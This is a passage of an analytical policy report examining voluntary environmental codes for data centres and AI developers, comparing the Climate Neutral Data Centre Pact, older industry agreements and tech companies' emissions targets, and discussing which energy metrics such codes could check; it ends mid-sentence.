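The industry wrote the Pact itself, in cooperation with the Commission. Two trade associations, CISPE for cloud companies and EUDCA for data centres, set it up in January 2021. It began with 25 companies and 17 associations, and 81 operators had signed by late 2022, according to the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact's *CNDCP exceeds 100 signatories in under two years* (2022). Unlike the EU code, it contains numerical targets. The current ones are in the Climate Neutral Data Center Pact's *Initiative for Climate Neutral Data Centers in Europe* (2025):

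| Subject | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | PUE of 1.3 in cool climates, 1.4 in warm ones | Start of 2025 for new data centres, start of 2030 for existing ones |
| Clean energy | Buy enough renewable or hourly carbon-free energy to match 75% of electricity use, then 100% | End of 2025, then end of 2030 |
| Water | At most 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour where new data centres use drinking water in water-stressed, cool areas | Start of 2025 for new data centres; end of 2040 for existing ones that replace their cooling |
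| Used servers | Assess all of them for reuse, repair or recycling, and set a percentage target for repair and reuse | None |
| Waste heat | Explore whether nearby heating systems could use it | None |

The definitions in the appendix make these targets much weaker. A data centre counts as new only if construction began after 1 January 2025, and it has to meet the PUE target only at full capacity, which the Pact defines as 24 months after opening. The 2025 deadline therefore applied to no data centre, and none has to meet the target before January 2027.

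The delay is sensible because a half-empty data centre still has to run much of its cooling and so has a poor PUE. But a company that advertised a 2025 target was making a promise that nobody could check until years later.

The Pact sets a data centre's water limit by multiplying 0.4 by factors for climate, local water stress and type of water. In a cool area with little water stress, the limit for drinking water is 0.4 × 1 × 5 × 1 = 2 litres per kilowatt-hour. In a warm one it is 2.2, almost as high as the 2.24 that Microsoft reported for Arizona. Onitiu and colleagues give an EU average of 0.58, so a site could use over three times the average and still comply. Allowing more water use where water is plentiful is reasonable, but limits this loose would rarely force anyone to change a design.

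A company can count all its EU sites together towards the 75% clean energy target. Suppose it uses three quarters of its electricity in Sweden, fully covered by wind contracts, and a quarter in Poland, with no clean energy contracts. It meets the target without doing anything in Poland. Companies can also choose their own calculation method, provided that the method is public.

The wording may also have weakened. Operators "agree to take the following actions" in *Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact*, an undated version on the website of EUDCA, one of the founders. In the 2025 text, they "believe that data centers in Europe can meet" the thresholds.

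### An audit that ended before the first deadline

On paper, the Pact had a better verification system than most voluntary codes. Signatories had to certify their adherence by July 2023, using data for 2022, and then every four years. In December 2022 the Pact announced that signatories would have to use accredited outside auditors.

Brocklehurst counted the entries on the Pact's public register in October 2023, just over three months after the deadline. Of the 88 signatories, only 11, or one in eight, had the full certificate. Another 46 had certified themselves, seven were waiting for certification, 21 had only signed and three had lapsed.

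Data Centre Solutions' *CNDCP announces first certifications of adherence* reports a much more favourable result, with 95% of the first cohort, with nearly 75% of Europe's data-centre capacity, certified as meeting their obligations. The two accounts may be compatible, because the first cohort was only part of the membership, a few very large companies hold much of the capacity, and the higher figure may include companies that certified themselves.

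The certificate confirmed only that a company had the processes it needed to collect data and meet its targets by 2030, not that it had met any of them. The chemical industry's audits under Responsible Care had the same limitation and made no detectable difference to emissions.

In June 2025 the Climate Neutral Data Center Pact (2025) stopped requiring audits against its goals. Its chair, Matt Pullen, said that "the era of self-regulation has passed". Members are still expected to commit to the 2030 targets, but they can now show their progress through the reports that EU law requires. Avoiding duplicate paperwork is a fair reason for the change, but the change also means that the Pact's only completed round of certification covered 2022, three years before the first clean-energy deadline.

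The Climate Neutral Data Center Pact doesn't appear to have published any results against its 2025 targets. Its *Working Groups* page marks clean energy and water as "Achieved" and energy efficiency as "Ongoing", but gives no figures. The water label is especially hard to interpret because, according to the same entry, the group will agree on a way to measure water conservation "later this year".

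Sector-wide figures suggest that the 75% clean-energy target was easy to meet. Renewables supplied 87% of the energy used by the EU data centres covered by a June 2025 Commission report, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The report predates the Pact's deadline and was not limited to its members. The Pact may have helped the sector reach 87%, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of cheaper renewables and companies' own climate goals.

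The PUE target does not look demanding for the largest data centres either. Onitiu and colleagues cite an average of 1.21 for those above 10 megawatts, well below 1.3. Germany's Blue Angel, a voluntary label, now requires 100% renewable electricity, and a PUE of 1.25 or less for data centres that opened in 2024 or later. The Pact's target is more demanding for smaller and older data centres, which have until 2030 to meet it.

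The Pact compares well on coverage with the law that replaced its audits. Only about 770 data centres, or 36% of those eligible, took part in the reporting round behind the 87% figure, so the legal duty to report didn't produce complete data at the first attempt. The Pact's members hold most of the capacity, and it could have filled some of the gap if it had published the data it collected.

### A tax discount for British data centres

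In July 2014 Britain opened its Climate Change Agreements to colocation data centres, and operators that met a target for PUE paid less energy tax. Bertoldi and colleagues report that the 98 sites taking part in the first year used about 2 TWh, out of an estimated 2.2 to 2.5 TWh for the whole sector. That is at least 80% coverage, compared with 4% to 8% for the EU code. More than 150 sites were taking part by 2020.

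The target was a cut in PUE of 1% from its starting level by the end of 2014, rising in steps to 15% by the end of 2020. The sites started from an average of about 1.93, so a 15% cut would bring them to 1.64. Respondents to the Uptime Institute's worldwide survey already reported an average of 1.65 in 2013, before the British agreement came into force. The British sites may have been older and harder to improve than those in the survey, but a target that gave them until 2020 to reach the 2013 survey average was not ambitious. As with the manufacturers in the same scheme, companies joined because of the discount, but it did not ensure that they promised much.

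### Television boxes, games consoles and printers

The US pay-TV industry used a voluntary agreement to avoid regulation of set-top boxes, the devices that decode cable and satellite television. The boxes used nearly as much power when nobody was watching as when somebody was, and in 2011 the US Department of Energy took the first steps towards a mandatory efficiency standard. In December 2012, 15 pay-TV providers and manufacturers, including Comcast, DirecTV and AT&T, announced a voluntary agreement instead. The providers served about 90% of pay-TV households.

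The companies promised that at least 90% of the boxes they bought from 2014 onwards would meet Energy Star's efficiency levels. A year later, energy-efficiency campaigners joined a stricter version of the agreement and the department withdrew its proposed rule. It mattered that the campaigners signed, because they were the most likely to press for a law if the companies broke their word. An independent administrator collected data from each company and published a report every year.

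Those reports show that the boxes' national electricity use fell by well over a third by the end of the decade. Critics can argue that the targets followed a trend already under way. About 85% of the boxes that providers bought in 2013 met the required level, a year before the commitment took effect. Households were also cancelling pay television, and newer systems replaced several full-sized recorders with one recorder and a few small, low-power boxes. Companies had already signed the agreement by 2013, so some of that year's purchases may have been a response to it, and the 85% figure doesn't prove that it was pointless. But the agreement achieved less than the total fall in electricity use suggests.

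The EU wrote this kind of bargain into its ecodesign law, which set efficiency standards for products. An industry could propose a voluntary agreement in place of a regulation. The Commission's 2016 guidelines said that the signatories should account for at least 80% of the units sold in the EU, and that at least 90% of their own units should comply. An independent inspector checked the results. The coverage rule limited free-riding, since an agreement with too few signatories didn't count as an alternative to law. The compliance rule left room for products that were hard to improve.

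Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo make nearly all games consoles, so they easily met the coverage threshold. Their agreement limited the power a console could draw while showing menus or playing video, and required consoles to switch off automatically after a period without use. It set no limit for playing games, which is the main use of a console and the one that draws the most power. The companies argued that a cap would restrict what new consoles could do.

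Printer manufacturers also had an agreement, but the Commission wanted a revised version to do more about issues such as the reuse of ink and toner cartridges. It judged the industry's proposal inadequate and announced in its 2022 work plan that it would prepare binding rules. Manufacturers had not made an acceptable offer even though the threat of regulation was evidently real. They earn much of their profit from cartridges, so an agreement that made cartridges easier to reuse could have cost them more than waiting for regulation.

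### Why AI models are harder to cover

Before a television box leaves the factory, engineers have largely determined how much power it will use. A laboratory can therefore learn much about other boxes of the same model by testing one, and the result stays valid for as long as people keep them. Cooling systems also change slowly. An AI developer, however, can replace a model or change how it runs without changing the hardware, so a figure for energy per request could be out of date within months of an audit. For example, Onitiu and colleagues describe batching, in which software groups users' requests so that chips process them together and use less energy on each.

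The Pact's first audit round covered 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year. On the Pact's four-year cycle, a second round would have covered 2026, so the generative AI boom up to then would have fallen between two audits. Yearly reports, such as those on set-top boxes, would have caught much more of it. The EU code's yearly updates to its list would also suit AI better than a target fixed for a decade.

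Existing agreements also can't cover AI simply by signing up more data centres. Onitiu and colleagues note that outsiders can't tell how much of a data centre's processing is for AI, and that operators are often unable or unwilling to say. When Google reports on its five sites under the EU code, the figures combine searches, email, video and AI. A data centre could switch most of its servers from storing files to running a chatbot and keep the same PUE, because PUE measures only energy overhead, such as cooling.

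Developers might also ask for an exemption like the one console makers obtained. They could accept limits on idle servers and short text replies, where efficiency is improving quickly anyway, but exclude video generation and agents that work for hours. They could reasonably argue that capping these tasks might block something useful, but the tasks use far more energy per request, so an agreement that excluded them could cover most requests but only a small part of the electricity used.

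As with consoles and pay television, a few companies dominate the AI market, so an 80% coverage rule would be easier to meet among leading AI developers than among the thousands of companies that run data centres. But demand for AI is growing fast, whereas Americans were giving up their set-top boxes, and their total electricity use would probably have fallen even under a weak agreement.

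## Have AI companies kept the promises they already made?

Google, Microsoft and Amazon set their main climate targets around 2020, before the boom in generative AI. The final deadlines are in 2030 and 2040, so none of the three has missed one yet, but their emissions have risen by more than half since their baseline years. These are the companies' own targets, not codes of conduct, but they are the best evidence of how AI companies treat an environmental promise once it becomes expensive to keep.

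| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Halve emissions and reach net zero by 2030 | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | Net zero by 2040 |
| Starting year | 2019 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Emissions in 2025 (million tonnes) | 14.5 | 21.1 | 80.8 |
| Change since starting year | +81% | +62% | +58% |
| Change from 2024 to 2025 | +18% | +27% | +16% |

Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its 2025 figures cover July 2024 to June 2025. All three totals use market-based figures for electricity, which give companies credit for the clean energy they buy.

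### How far off course the companies are

Google's emissions in 2019 were about 8 million tonnes, so its target for 2030 is about 4 million. Cutting by the same amount each year would have brought emissions down to 5.8 million tonnes in 2025, but Google emitted two and a half times that. It would now have to cut emissions by 72% in five years to meet the target. ESG Dive reports that Google's total leaves out emissions from some purchases that the company considers peripheral to its business or hard to influence. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* puts the supply-chain emissions of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at 15.9 million tonnes. Google counts only 11.6 million towards its target, according to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*.

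Microsoft promised to be "carbon negative" by 2030, and by 2050 to remove all the carbon it has ever emitted, as OPB's *Microsoft’s climate-warming emissions surge 25%, driven by AI* (2026) recounts. It can keep emitting under this promise if it pays others to take enough carbon dioxide out of the air. Microsoft expects the 29 removal projects it added in 2025 to remove more than 45 million tonnes over three decades, according to its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026). That averages about 1.5 million tonnes a year, compared with emissions of 21 million. Earlier contracts will add to it, but Microsoft bought 80% fewer removal credits than in the same period a year earlier, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Loupia's *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante* (2026). Its chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, declined to say directly whether the company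 was still on track for 2030, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026).

Amazon's deadline is 2040, ten years later than the others'. Its sustainability chief said in Semafor's *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* that emissions would keep rising for years because of data-centre construction. Amazon says that when it co-founded the Climate Pledge in 2019, it expected growth to raise emissions in the near term. A near-term rise is consistent with the 2040 deadline, but it means outsiders can't use the target to judge the company while it is building fastest.

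The companies have done better on promises that have little to do with computing. Google aimed to make at least half of the plastic in its devices recycled or renewable by 2025 and reached 48%. Microsoft had almost eliminated single-use plastic from its main product packaging by the end of that year. It also replenished more water than it withdrew, five years before its deadline, by paying for water projects. But its withdrawals nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025, and half of the water it withdrew in 2025 came from areas under water stress. A company can keep a promise to compensate for what it uses even as it uses more, provided the compensation is cheap enough.

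### Which promises have changed

No company in the table has formally abandoned its main target, but several of the supporting promises and claims have changed.

**Google** claimed to be carbon neutral from 2007 to 2022 because it bought credits to offset the emissions it couldn't avoid. It stopped applying credits to its emissions in 2023, but from 2030, when its target falls due, it plans to count credits for carbon removal and for cuts in other powerful greenhouse gases. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), its chief sustainability officer, Kate Brandt, describes the 2030 goals as "moonshots" that were "intentionally aspirational" from the start and acknowledges that they are getting harder to reach. A company that describes its promise as an aspiration is hard to accuse of breaking it, and a code that let signatories describe their commitments that way would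 have the same weakness.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) reported in May that Microsoft had discussed delaying or dropping its 2030 goal of matching its electricity use with renewable energy every hour. Reuters' *Microsoft may shelve 2030 clean energy target as AI lifts power use* (2026) reported that the company had not yet made a final decision. Hourly matching is much harder than annual matching because a company can't count surplus solar power from midday against the electricity its servers use at night.

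Microsoft has also stopped buying a cheap kind of renewable energy certificate, which made its reported emissions look worse. A certificate shows that someone generated a unit of renewable electricity, and companies can buy it separately from the electricity. If it comes from a wind farm that has been running for years, buying it probably adds no clean power to the grid. After Microsoft stopped, its market-based emissions from electricity rose by 945% in a year, while its electricity use rose by only 24%.

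Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* shows how much of the increase was due to accounting. Location-based emissions, which ignore certificates, rose by 21%, from 10.0 to 12.0 million tonnes. If market-based emissions had stayed at the previous year's 0.26 million tonnes, Microsoft's total would have risen by about 12% instead of 27%. Microsoft gives the increase as 25% because its preferred total also credits certificates for low-carbon fuels and some renewable electricity used by its customers. Microsoft got worse headlines for giving up a weak claim, and a code that ranked signatories by market-based emissions would penalize the same decision.

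Amazon has a new target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants*. It still aims to reach net zero by 2040.

### Why a company can meet an intensity goal while its emissions rise

An intensity goal limits emissions per unit of something, such as a kilowatt-hour or a dollar of revenue. Total emissions still rise if the number of units grows faster than emissions per unit fall.

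Between 2019 and 2025, Amazon cut its emissions per dollar of revenue by 38%, but its revenue grew by 156%. Its total emissions should therefore have risen by about 59% (0.62 × 2.56 = 1.59), which fits the 58% increase reported in Transport Topics' *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025*. Amazon calls this decoupling growth from emissions, even though its total emissions rose. Emissions per dollar of revenue can also fall when a company raises its prices, even if its actual emissions stay the same.

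Even this measure rose in 2025, from 109 to 113 grams per dollar, its first increase since Amazon began tracking it. If it had stayed at 109, emissions would have risen by about 8.4 million tonnes instead of 11.3 million. Sales growth therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the increase, and higher emissions per dollar account for the rest.

The new target measures carbon per unit of electricity, which is harder to improve just by raising prices. But even if Amazon meets it exactly, its emissions from electricity will be higher than in 2019 if its electricity use grows by more than 186%. Microsoft's use grew by 244% in only five years. If Amazon's grew by the same percentage over the 11 years its target covers, its emissions from electricity would be 20% higher than in 2019, even with the target met.

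Intensity goals have a reasonable defence. When a business moves its records from an old server room to an efficient Amazon data centre, Amazon's emissions rise but global emissions may fall, and a cap on Amazon's total would discourage the move. The argument is much weaker for generative AI, because most of that computing did not exist a few years ago.

### Testing the companies' explanations

Companies give three main reasons for being off track to meet their emissions targets: demand for AI has grown faster than expected, electricity grids are not getting cleaner fast enough, and new clean power takes years to connect. They add that their emissions would be far higher without the clean energy they buy.

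Microsoft's published figures show that its electricity use rose from 10.8 TWh in 2020 to 37.0 TWh in 2025. Dividing its location-based emissions by its electricity use gives about 402 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 325 in 2025. The electricity available where Microsoft operates therefore became 19% cleaner, perhaps partly because the company built in different places. That electricity would have had to become 71% cleaner over the five years to keep emissions level. Slow grids are a real problem, but no large grid could plausibly have changed fast enough to offset the growth in demand, and the companies decide how much to build.

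OPB also mentions an off-grid data centre that will run only on natural gas generators. A company may choose such a site to avoid a long wait for a grid connection, but the site's emissions will not fall as the public grid gets cleaner.

Clean-energy purchases have a large effect on paper, and it varies by region. These are emissions from purchased energy in 2025, in millions of tonnes:

| Region | Google, location-based | Google, market-based | Microsoft, location-based | Microsoft, market-based |
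|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.7 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 0.001 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Asia (Google: Asia-Pacific) | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| World | 15.1 | 2.8 | 12.0 | 2.7 |

In North America, clean-power contracts remove 93% of Google's location-based emissions and nearly all of Microsoft's. In Asia, they remove 16% of Google's and 35% of Microsoft's. This supports part of the companies' case. Both buy heavily where clean power is easy to buy, and most of their remaining emissions come from Asia, where Brandt says land shortages, high construction costs and regulation hold clean power back. She is describing Google's suppliers, whose emissions helped push up its supply-chain total by 25% in 2025, but Google's own sites in the region seem to face the same limits.

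The table also shows how much the results depend on counting the contracts as clean electricity. Brandt writes that Google cut its operational emissions by 2% while its electricity demand rose by 37%, and that this proves growth and carbon emissions can be decoupled. But the 2% is a market-based figure, which counts the contracts. Google's share of carbon-free energy fell from 66% to about 65% in the same year. Since Google used 37% more electricity, the part that was not carbon-free must have grown by about 40%.

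Both companies say they matched 100% of their electricity use with renewable energy, a figure that includes renewable power already in the local grid. Microsoft's own contracts and on-site generation covered 34.5 of its 37.0 TWh, or 93%.

Google's clean energy purchases may reduce emissions more in future. In 2025 it signed agreements for over 12 gigawatts of new clean energy, a record for the company, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Power stations that haven't been built yet couldn't reduce emissions in 2025, so it would be unfair to judge the contracts on that year's figures, but also premature to credit Google with reductions that haven't happened.

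Google also estimates that its carbon footprint would have been five times larger without its clean-energy purchases and more efficient hardware and software. Much of that saving fails the test of additionality, because a company with Google's electricity bill would buy efficient chips even without a voluntary commitment.

Google also claims that nine of its products helped others avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, about three times its own emissions. The nine include thermostats and fuel-saving routes in Google Maps. These may be useful, but they aren't chatbots, and Google could offer them without most of its new data centres. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) examined a collection of prominent claims about AI's climate benefits and found that most also concerned older, cheaper kinds of AI. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence.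 Joshi is a firm critic of the industry and wrote the report with campaign groups, but readers can check whether a claim has a citation.

### Did electricity use really rise by 240%?

In November 2026, during the climate talks at Antalya, Borenstein and McDermott reported a finding by Climate Action Against Disinformation that the biggest technology companies' electricity use had risen 240% between 2022 and 2025. Twenty climate and anti-disinformation organisations formed the campaigning coalition in 2021, by its own account, to counter what they saw as attacks on that year's UN climate summit. The coalition has an interest in high estimates of the companies' electricity use, and the companies have an interest in low ones.

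A 240% rise in the companies' combined electricity use in three years doesn't fit well with what they publish. Microsoft's use rose by 104% between 2022 and 2025, and by 244% only when measured from 2020. Google's use rose by about 250%, but over the six years from 2019 to 2025. For the combined figure to be right, the other companies' use would have to have grown far faster than Microsoft's.

Amazon might account for some of the gap. Ketan Joshi, the analyst behind *The AI Climate Hoax*, contributed a chapter to the coalition's report. His charts in *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026) use an estimate for Amazon because, he says, the company stopped disclosing its data a few years ago. Any error in an estimate for one of the largest users would carry over into a total that includes it. Somebody may also have misreported a rise *to* 240% of the 2022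 level, which is an increase of 140%, as a rise *of* 240%. That is a guess, but 140% would be much easier to reconcile with Microsoft's accounts. Either way, Microsoft's electricity use doubled in three years, which is reason enough for concern.

In his chapter, Joshi estimates that the companies emitted 310 million tonnes more between 2022 and 2025 than their targets allowed. In a summary of the findings, Joshi (2026) puts Google's emissions at more than four times its target, Microsoft's at two and a half times and Amazon's at about double. The companies' main targets are for 2030 or 2040, so these multiples depend on the path assumed for the years before then. The Google figure also uses "unadjusted" emissions, which don't apply the company's exclusions and clean-energy claims. With Google's own accounting and a straight path, the multiple is about two and a half. That still supports Joshi's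 criticism that Google is far off course, though the gap is considerably smaller.

Joshi concludes that nobody should trust the industry's voluntary promises any longer and that governments should regulate instead. The first conclusion is a fair reading of the emissions figures, but the second needs more support, because companies that missed their own unenforced targets might behave differently under a code with checks and penalties.

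### Meta and developers that rent

Meta set a goal in 2020 of reaching net-zero emissions across its value chain by 2030. Joshi wrote on 9 November 2026 that he had updated his figures for every company except Meta, which had seemingly not released any data that year. Voluntary targets don't oblige companies to publish data in a bad year, and without it outsiders can't tell whether Meta's emissions followed the same path as the others'. A late report alone is weak evidence that Meta has abandoned its goal.

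Developers that rent computing are harder to judge from published accounts. When OpenAI runs a model in a Microsoft data centre, Microsoft counts the electricity. Microsoft breaks down its emissions by source, region and type of gas, and in 2026 it improved its reporting by starting to publish energy and water use by metropolitan area. It doesn't break these figures down by customer, so nobody can work out from them how much of the 37 TWh ran OpenAI's models. The same problem would arise for Anthropic or any other developer whose data centre provider doesn't report electricity use by customer.

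The pledges that OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba have signed set no limit on emissions, so even full compliance would show little about how much these companies emit.

### The White House commitments of 2023

AI companies have also made voluntary promises on subjects other than the environment. In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments on the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI from seven companies in July and another eight companies in September (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

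The first round of commitments, in July, covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have released one model after another without any of them being in scope. From the second round, in September, the commitments covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. An environmental code that applied only to "the largest models" would have the same loophole as the July wording.

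Some of the commitments are specific enough for an outsider to check. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies agree to publish a report on every significant new model they release, including its safety evaluations and limitations, and to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who find weaknesses in their systems.

Other commitments are much vaguer. Companies promised to "work toward" sharing information about risks and to "prioritize" research on harms to society, but didn't specify a budget, number of staff or date. If a company hired one researcher, it could claim to have kept the second promise and a critic could deny it, without either being clearly wrong. The commitment to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is fairly concrete, but the public can't check it without a trusted inspector, because a company that described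 its defences in full would help thieves. Developers might similarly argue that disclosing their electricity use would reveal to competitors how large their models are.

None of the eight commitments covers the energy, water or emissions of AI itself. Climate change appears only in the last one, as an example of a problem that companies will use AI to help solve.

The climate targets are much more precise than most of these commitments. Google named a percentage, a baseline and a year, so anyone can calculate that it now needs a 72% cut to meet its target. It is off course despite that precision, and so far it has faced little formal pressure over the gap. Shortly before Google published its 2026 report, proposals for more disclosure on its net-zero plans and AI use failed at its annual shareholders' meeting.

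## What must a code measure so that its promises can be checked?

Drafters of a code need to choose the quantity it measures as carefully as the target. Between May 2024 and May 2025, Google cut the energy used by its median AI text prompt by a factor of 33, but its total electricity use rose by 37% in 2025 because it was running far more computing. Google would have easily met a code that limited energy per prompt but breached one that held total electricity use steady.

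### Energy per request

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, reported the 33-fold cut. They work for Google, and they measured the power drawn by the machines behind its Gemini assistant and divided the energy by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. They also recalculated the figure with a narrower method, closer to that of most outside studies, which counts only the AI chips and samples only the most efficient tenth of data centres:

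| Source of energy use | Wide boundary (Wh per prompt) | Narrow boundary (Wh per prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | – |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.02 | – |
| Cooling and other overheads | 0.02 | – |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.10 |

A developer that switched from the wide method to the narrow one could cut its reported energy per request by 58% without saving any electricity.

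Even the wide method leaves out training, users' own devices and the outside networks that carry prompts to the data centre. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, points out that Google's paper also doesn't precisely define a prompt. The missing definition will matter more as agents spread, because one instruction to an agent can set off many runs of the model.

Google's "median" is also calculated in an unusual way. The researchers calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the assistant, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. If every model ranked above that one had used twice as much energy, the published figure would have been the same. They chose a median because a few very demanding prompts can pull the mean far above what a typical user causes. That is a good reason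 if the aim is to describe a typical prompt, but total energy is the number of prompts times the mean, so nobody can work it out from a median.

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, estimated how much a figure for the typical request could understate electricity use. They had no measurements from closed models, so they simulated requests using the designs of four open ones. The median request used 0.297 Wh, close to the companies' published figures, but the mean was 0.797 Wh. The most demanding 10% of requests accounted for 58% of the energy. For a university with 20,000 students, multiplying the median by the number of prompts people typed gave less than a third of the modelled electricity use. In a scenario for 2030 with heavy use of agents, it gave about a fifteenth. The exact ratios are uncertain because the mix of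 tasks is an assumption, but any mix with a few very demanding requests would also make the estimate too low.

Many demanding requests involve reasoning, in which a model generates long intermediate text before it answers. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) tested one model, Qwen 3 32B, on conversation and on problem solving with reasoning switched on. Problem solving produced 11 times as much text, and each piece of text took 2.1 times as much energy, so a response used 23 times as much energy. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning multiplied energy use by only 3.7 on average across 44 pairs of tests, each using the same model and tasks with reasoning on and off. The 23-fold figure also reflects the change from conversation to problem solving. In the paired tests, reasoning raised scores on the test suite by a median of 4.5 points.

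A developer could mislead readers with accurate figures by reporting the median energy per request instead of the mean. Suppose 90% of its requests are simple and use 0.2 Wh each, while 10% are demanding and use 5 Wh each, so the mean is 0.68 Wh. If the developer then halves the energy of the simple requests and doubles that of the demanding ones, the median falls by 50% but the mean rises by 60%, to 1.09 Wh.

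Other developers have published less than Google. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh, but he did not say how the figure was calculated or what it covered, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's service uses more energy per query than Google's. Microsoft Research reported a median of 0.31 Wh. Mistral, a French developer, commissioned a peer-reviewed life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model with France's environment agency and the consultancy Carbone 4. According to Elsworth and colleagues' summary, a 400-token response (a token is a word or part of a word) caused emissions of 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and used 45 millilitres of water.

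Google reports 0.03 grams of carbon emissions and 0.26 millilitres of water, so Mistral's figures look about 38 times higher for carbon and 170 times higher for water. Different accounting may explain much of the gap. Google counts only water that evaporates at its data centres, while a life-cycle assessment can include water used to generate the electricity and make the chips. Google also subtracts its clean-energy purchases from its carbon figure. A ranking based on these numbers could therefore penalise a company for counting more of its impact.

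These figures date from about 2025, and Garland and Heneghan still used the ones from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft as benchmarks in November 2026. No leading developer seems to have published fuller figures since then, though the models have changed a great deal.

Outsiders have started to estimate the energy use of closed models. In September 2026 Sustainable AI Group launched CLEER, a method that matches each closed model to an open one with similar performance and estimates its energy use from tests on known hardware. The *CLEER Dashboard* includes idle capacity, cooling and the manufacture of hardware. By default, it assumes a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from on-site gas generators, with carbon emissions of 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. Google's own calculation used 94 grams, so the dashboard's carbon figure for the same amount of electricity would be almost seven times as high. A developer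 that thinks such assumptions are unfair can publish its own measurements.

Energy per request is most useful to a code when developers report the mean for each type of task, along with the number of requests of that type. Multiplying each mean by its number of requests and adding the results gives a total that can be compared with electricity meter readings. If developers regard the number of requests as a commercial secret, they could show it only to an auditor.

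### Energy per training run

The usual way to estimate training energy is to multiply the number of chips by their average power, the hours they ran and the PUE. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, add an allowance for restarts, debugging and warm-up. If 10,000 chips draw an average of 0.7 kilowatts each for 60 days in a building with a PUE of 1.2, the run uses about 12.1 gigawatt-hours (GWh). If restarts and debugging add a quarter to the time, it uses about 15.1 GWh. A developer that reports only the successful run can leave out the extra 3 GWh, as well as the energy used by every experiment it abandoned.

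A limit per run would also be easy to get around, because a developer can split one long run into several shorter ones. A yearly total for all training and experiments avoids both problems.

Voluntary disclosure has been rare even among developers who publish their models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, has offered a field for training emissions since 2022, but fewer than 0.2% of the site's entries use it. Using the information available, Wang and colleagues estimated that training the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads produced about 60,000 tonnes of emissions, plus or minus 24,000. That is less than half a percent of what Google emitted in 2025 alone. The estimate is of little use for judging the largest closed models, whose developers rarely publish the necessary data.

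### PUE and the efficiency paradox

Suppose a data centre's computing equipment uses 100 GWh a year and its PUE is 1.36, so the whole site uses 136 GWh. The operator then expands until the equipment uses 300 GWh a year, and improves the PUE to 1.21. The site now uses 363 GWh, 167% more than before, even though its PUE has improved by 11%.

PUE can also get worse when an operator saves energy. If the operator of the original site switches off idle servers and cuts the equipment's energy use from 100 to 80 GWh, while cooling and other overheads stay at 36 GWh, the site's total energy use falls by 15% but its PUE rises from 1.36 to 1.45. A code that limited only PUE would penalise operators for using one of the cheapest ways to save electricity.

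Onitiu and colleagues build a broader argument on this weakness, which they call the efficiency paradox. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Measures that make computing more efficient, such as batching requests, save less and less as operators push them further, and cheaper computing attracts more use.
2. Because PUE and WUE are ratios to the energy used by computing equipment, savings in the equipment alone don't improve them. Operators have to improve the cooling as well.
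3. Better cooling for dense AI hardware requires expensive refitting, usually for a bigger load, and larger sites tend to have better ratios.
4. Operators can therefore keep reporting good scores by building larger sites, while local grids and water supplies bear the cost.

A falling PUE can hide growth in electricity use, even when the operator hasn't improved any existing building. If an operator keeps the 100 GWh site at 1.36 and opens another that uses 200 GWh for computing at 1.15, its average PUE drops to 1.22 while its total electricity use rises from 136 to 366 GWh.

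It is much less clear that the ratios cause the growth. An operator can improve its PUE from 1.36 to 1.21 without expanding, and it then uses 11% less electricity. Operators are building because customers want AI. If an operator would have tripled its computing anyway, the lower PUE saved 45 GWh, because it used 363 GWh instead of 408. Cheaper cooling can't explain much of the demand either. Using 11% less electricity for the same computing lowers the cost of that computing by less than 11%, since chips and staff also cost money, and a saving of that size is unlikely to make customers want three times as much.

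The argument that cheaper computing attracts more use is stronger for the models themselves. A 33-fold cut in energy per prompt could make many new uses affordable. Axios reported in June 2026 that Google's data centres were becoming more efficient while its electricity use, water use and emissions all reached records. We would expect this if cheaper computing attracted more use, but demand could also have grown for other reasons. Onitiu and colleagues acknowledge that no open data show data centres becoming less efficient overall, and they don't predict when the gains from technical improvements will run out.

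They propose three remedies, all within the EU's reporting rules for data centres:

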